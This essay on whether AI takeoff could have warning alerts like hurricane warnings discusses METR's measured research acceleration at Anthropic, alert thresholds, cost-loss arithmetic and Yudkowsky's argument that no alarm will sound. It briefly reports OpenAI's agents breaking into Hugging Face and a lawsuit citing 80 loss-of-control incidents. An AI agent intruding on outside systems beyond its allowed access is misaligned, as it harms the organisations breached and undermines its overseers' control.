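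OpenAI also has legal reasons to care what assessors publish. California sued it in the same week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Outside researchers need time and staff as well as access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites their admission that these agents had much worse judgment than people. Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the admission comes from the researchers.

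For an alert about takeoff, the largest gap is that none of the OpenAI assessors' first assessments is designed to measure how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. They cover alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards. METR measured this kind of speedup at Anthropic, but under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it listed in general terms what it had to leave out. If METR repeats the study under the October agreement, readers should be able to see more of the evidence.

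Whoever issues AI alerts will need an outside auditor, even if they are independent. NHC has no stake in its storms, yet the Inspector General found that it kept no performance statistics for its watches and warnings.

### Few agreed actions

When a hurricane warning reaches Port Ansel, the county knows which zones to evacuate and how long that takes. AI companies have similar written plans. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks can include "if-then" commitments, which tie a safeguard to a level of capability. Most are voluntary, and each company writes its own. Anthropic's plan for its acceleration threshold consists of better security and more internal monitoring, and includes no action by its competitors or any government.

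Yudkowsky sees the lack of a plan as evidence that people who want to wait are procrastinating. If we knew aliens would land in thirty years, he writes, anyone who proposed doing nothing yet should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when. He expects that few people who want to put off work on AI safety could produce one.

A reader of the essay suggests that even a fairly arbitrary signal might work for AI if people trained to respond to it, just as people leave a building when the fire alarm rings because they have practised since childhood. The Marine commanders in New Orleans trained in this way when they practised on fictional storms.

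AI companies could rehearse in the same way. An evaluator might announce on a Friday evening that a threshold has been crossed, and everyone would find out who can stop a training run and how long it takes. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by only about 5 percent in the extra time when stopping takes ten days instead of two, but it doubles when a government needs four months longer than it thought. Rehearsals would therefore help governments most, since they have the longest delays to discover.

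### When an AI alert would end

NHC lifts its alerts once a storm has passed or weakened, but AI capabilities persist. A model that can do a month of work today will still be able to do it next year, and a company can't take back a model it has published. An alert based on capability alone might therefore stay in force indefinitely, and people would stop paying attention to it.

An alert based on the pace of progress could end, because the pace can fall. It would need separate thresholds for starting and stopping, like NHC's. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic depended so much on the method that a single threshold of 2 could switch an alert on and off without any change at the company. Evaluators might issue an alert at 2 and lift it only after the pace had stayed below 1.3 for six months. Some measures would have to continue even then, just as a hurricane warning can remain in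 effect for high water after the wind has dropped. Protecting model weights is one such measure, because stolen weights are just as useful when progress is slow.

A long alert also changes how the cost-loss rule applies, because a pause in AI development has a cost every month, while an evacuation has a one-time cost. Suppose a pause costs 1 unit a month and would prevent a loss of 100 units. Continuing it is worthwhile only while the chance of that loss, if development resumed, is more than 1 percent a month. Companies and governments could review their estimate of that chance at fixed dates and let the alert lapse unless someone makes the case for renewing it. Letting the most important safeguards lapse by default may be too risky for a hazard this severe.

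### The argument that no alarm will sound

In his essay, Yudkowsky makes the more basic objection that no sign of AGI will ever persuade everyone that it is time to act. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but in five of the eight groups of three, nobody did. If the students in each group had acted independently, all three would have failed to report it less than 2 percent of the time. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

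On this account, the students in groups held back because they didn't want to look foolish. A fire alarm solves that problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky argues that AI will produce only the equivalent of smoke. Each achievement will show partly that AI has improved and partly that the task was easier than people thought, so sceptics can always discount it.

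Even experts may not see an AI breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Three years before Enrico Fermi oversaw a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, he was 90 percent confident that one was impossible. Progress depends on the few people who know the most, so a researcher outside the leading group can see no sign of a breakthrough that is months away. One reader objects that seeing no sign is still evidence, though weak, that no breakthrough is near.

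Another reader compares the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 appears, so no countdown is possible. But people can still prepare. If a response takes six rolls, the chance that a 1 comes up in that time is always about 26 percent. Someone who would act on a 10 percent chance should therefore start without waiting for a sign.

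Whether alerts can work for AI therefore depends on whether takeoff resembles the die or an approaching storm. The steady rise in time horizons and the measured acceleration at Anthropic look more like a storm. But if the last step needs a new idea, that step could come suddenly.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, is more hopeful about warning signs, which he calls canaries. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the canaries may collapse too late. If little time separates the last canary's collapse from AGI, people should start worrying well before it. The same objection applies to any alert, and the remedy is to act on an earlier, weaker sign, as cities with long clearance times already do.

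Events in November 2026 partly support Yudkowsky. In the first week of the month, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. A written definition therefore settled the question within about a week, which is much better than Yudkowsky expected any sign to do.

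But people can agree that the threshold has been met and still disagree about what it means. METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. People who want to wait can cite that limit against those who cite the nearly doubled pace of improvement as a reason to act.

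The National Hurricane Center issues hurricane warnings even though most towns in the warning area will escape hurricane-force winds. People act anyway because they know who issues the warnings and what they should do in response. An AI alert could also prompt action without agreement on the evidence, provided that companies and governments had accepted the issuer and the threshold beforehand.

Yudkowsky argues that institutions which ignore a danger for years don't suddenly become competent when a sign of it appears. The record since July is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face led to promises of embedded evaluators within two months, but OpenAI then delivered less than Altman had promised.

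### Acting on weak evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say how governments should resolve the dilemma.

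Entrenchment is a greater danger for AI than for hurricanes. A family that boards up its windows for nothing takes the boards down the next day, but a bad law can last for years. Suppose a rule costs 2 units a year and would prevent a loss of 100 units. If it lasts one year, it is worth having when the risk is above 2 percent. If nobody can repeal it for ten years and the threat comes only once, it costs 20 units and is worth having only when the risk is above 20 percent. Early rules should therefore have an expiry date, which lets governments act on weaker evidence.

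In February this year, Bengio and colleagues thought AI progress could plausibly slow, continue as before, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. By November, METR had good evidence of acceleration at one company. Anyone who had waited for that evidence knew much more but had nine months less to prepare.

People who favour early action think the possible loss is large enough to justify acting even on weak signs. Etzioni's case against them, as the forum post reconstructs it, depends on the claims that such a loss is very improbable and that worrying about it distracts from nearer problems, such as AI's effect on jobs. METR's findings make the first claim harder to maintain. The second still has some merit, since officials who are drafting the terms of a pause can't spend the same hours on unemployment insurance.

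Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, instead expect AI to change society gradually, and would rather build general resilience than prepare for a sudden takeoff. Both contributed to Bengio's report, which doesn't necessarily represent their views. METR's findings count against steady progress inside one company, but they don't show how fast the rest of the economy will adopt better models, so gradual change remains possible outside the laboratories.

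Resilience also makes alerts easier to use. Suppose a response costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, so that hospitals and power companies should respond once the probability of harm exceeds 10 percent. If tested backups cut the potential loss to 50, that threshold rises to 20 percent and they can wait for better evidence. Similarly, a family in a strong house on high ground can wait longer than one in a mobile home by the shore. General resilience helps less with harms that can't be repaired afterwards, such as the theft of a model's weights, which still require protection before anyone is sure of the danger.
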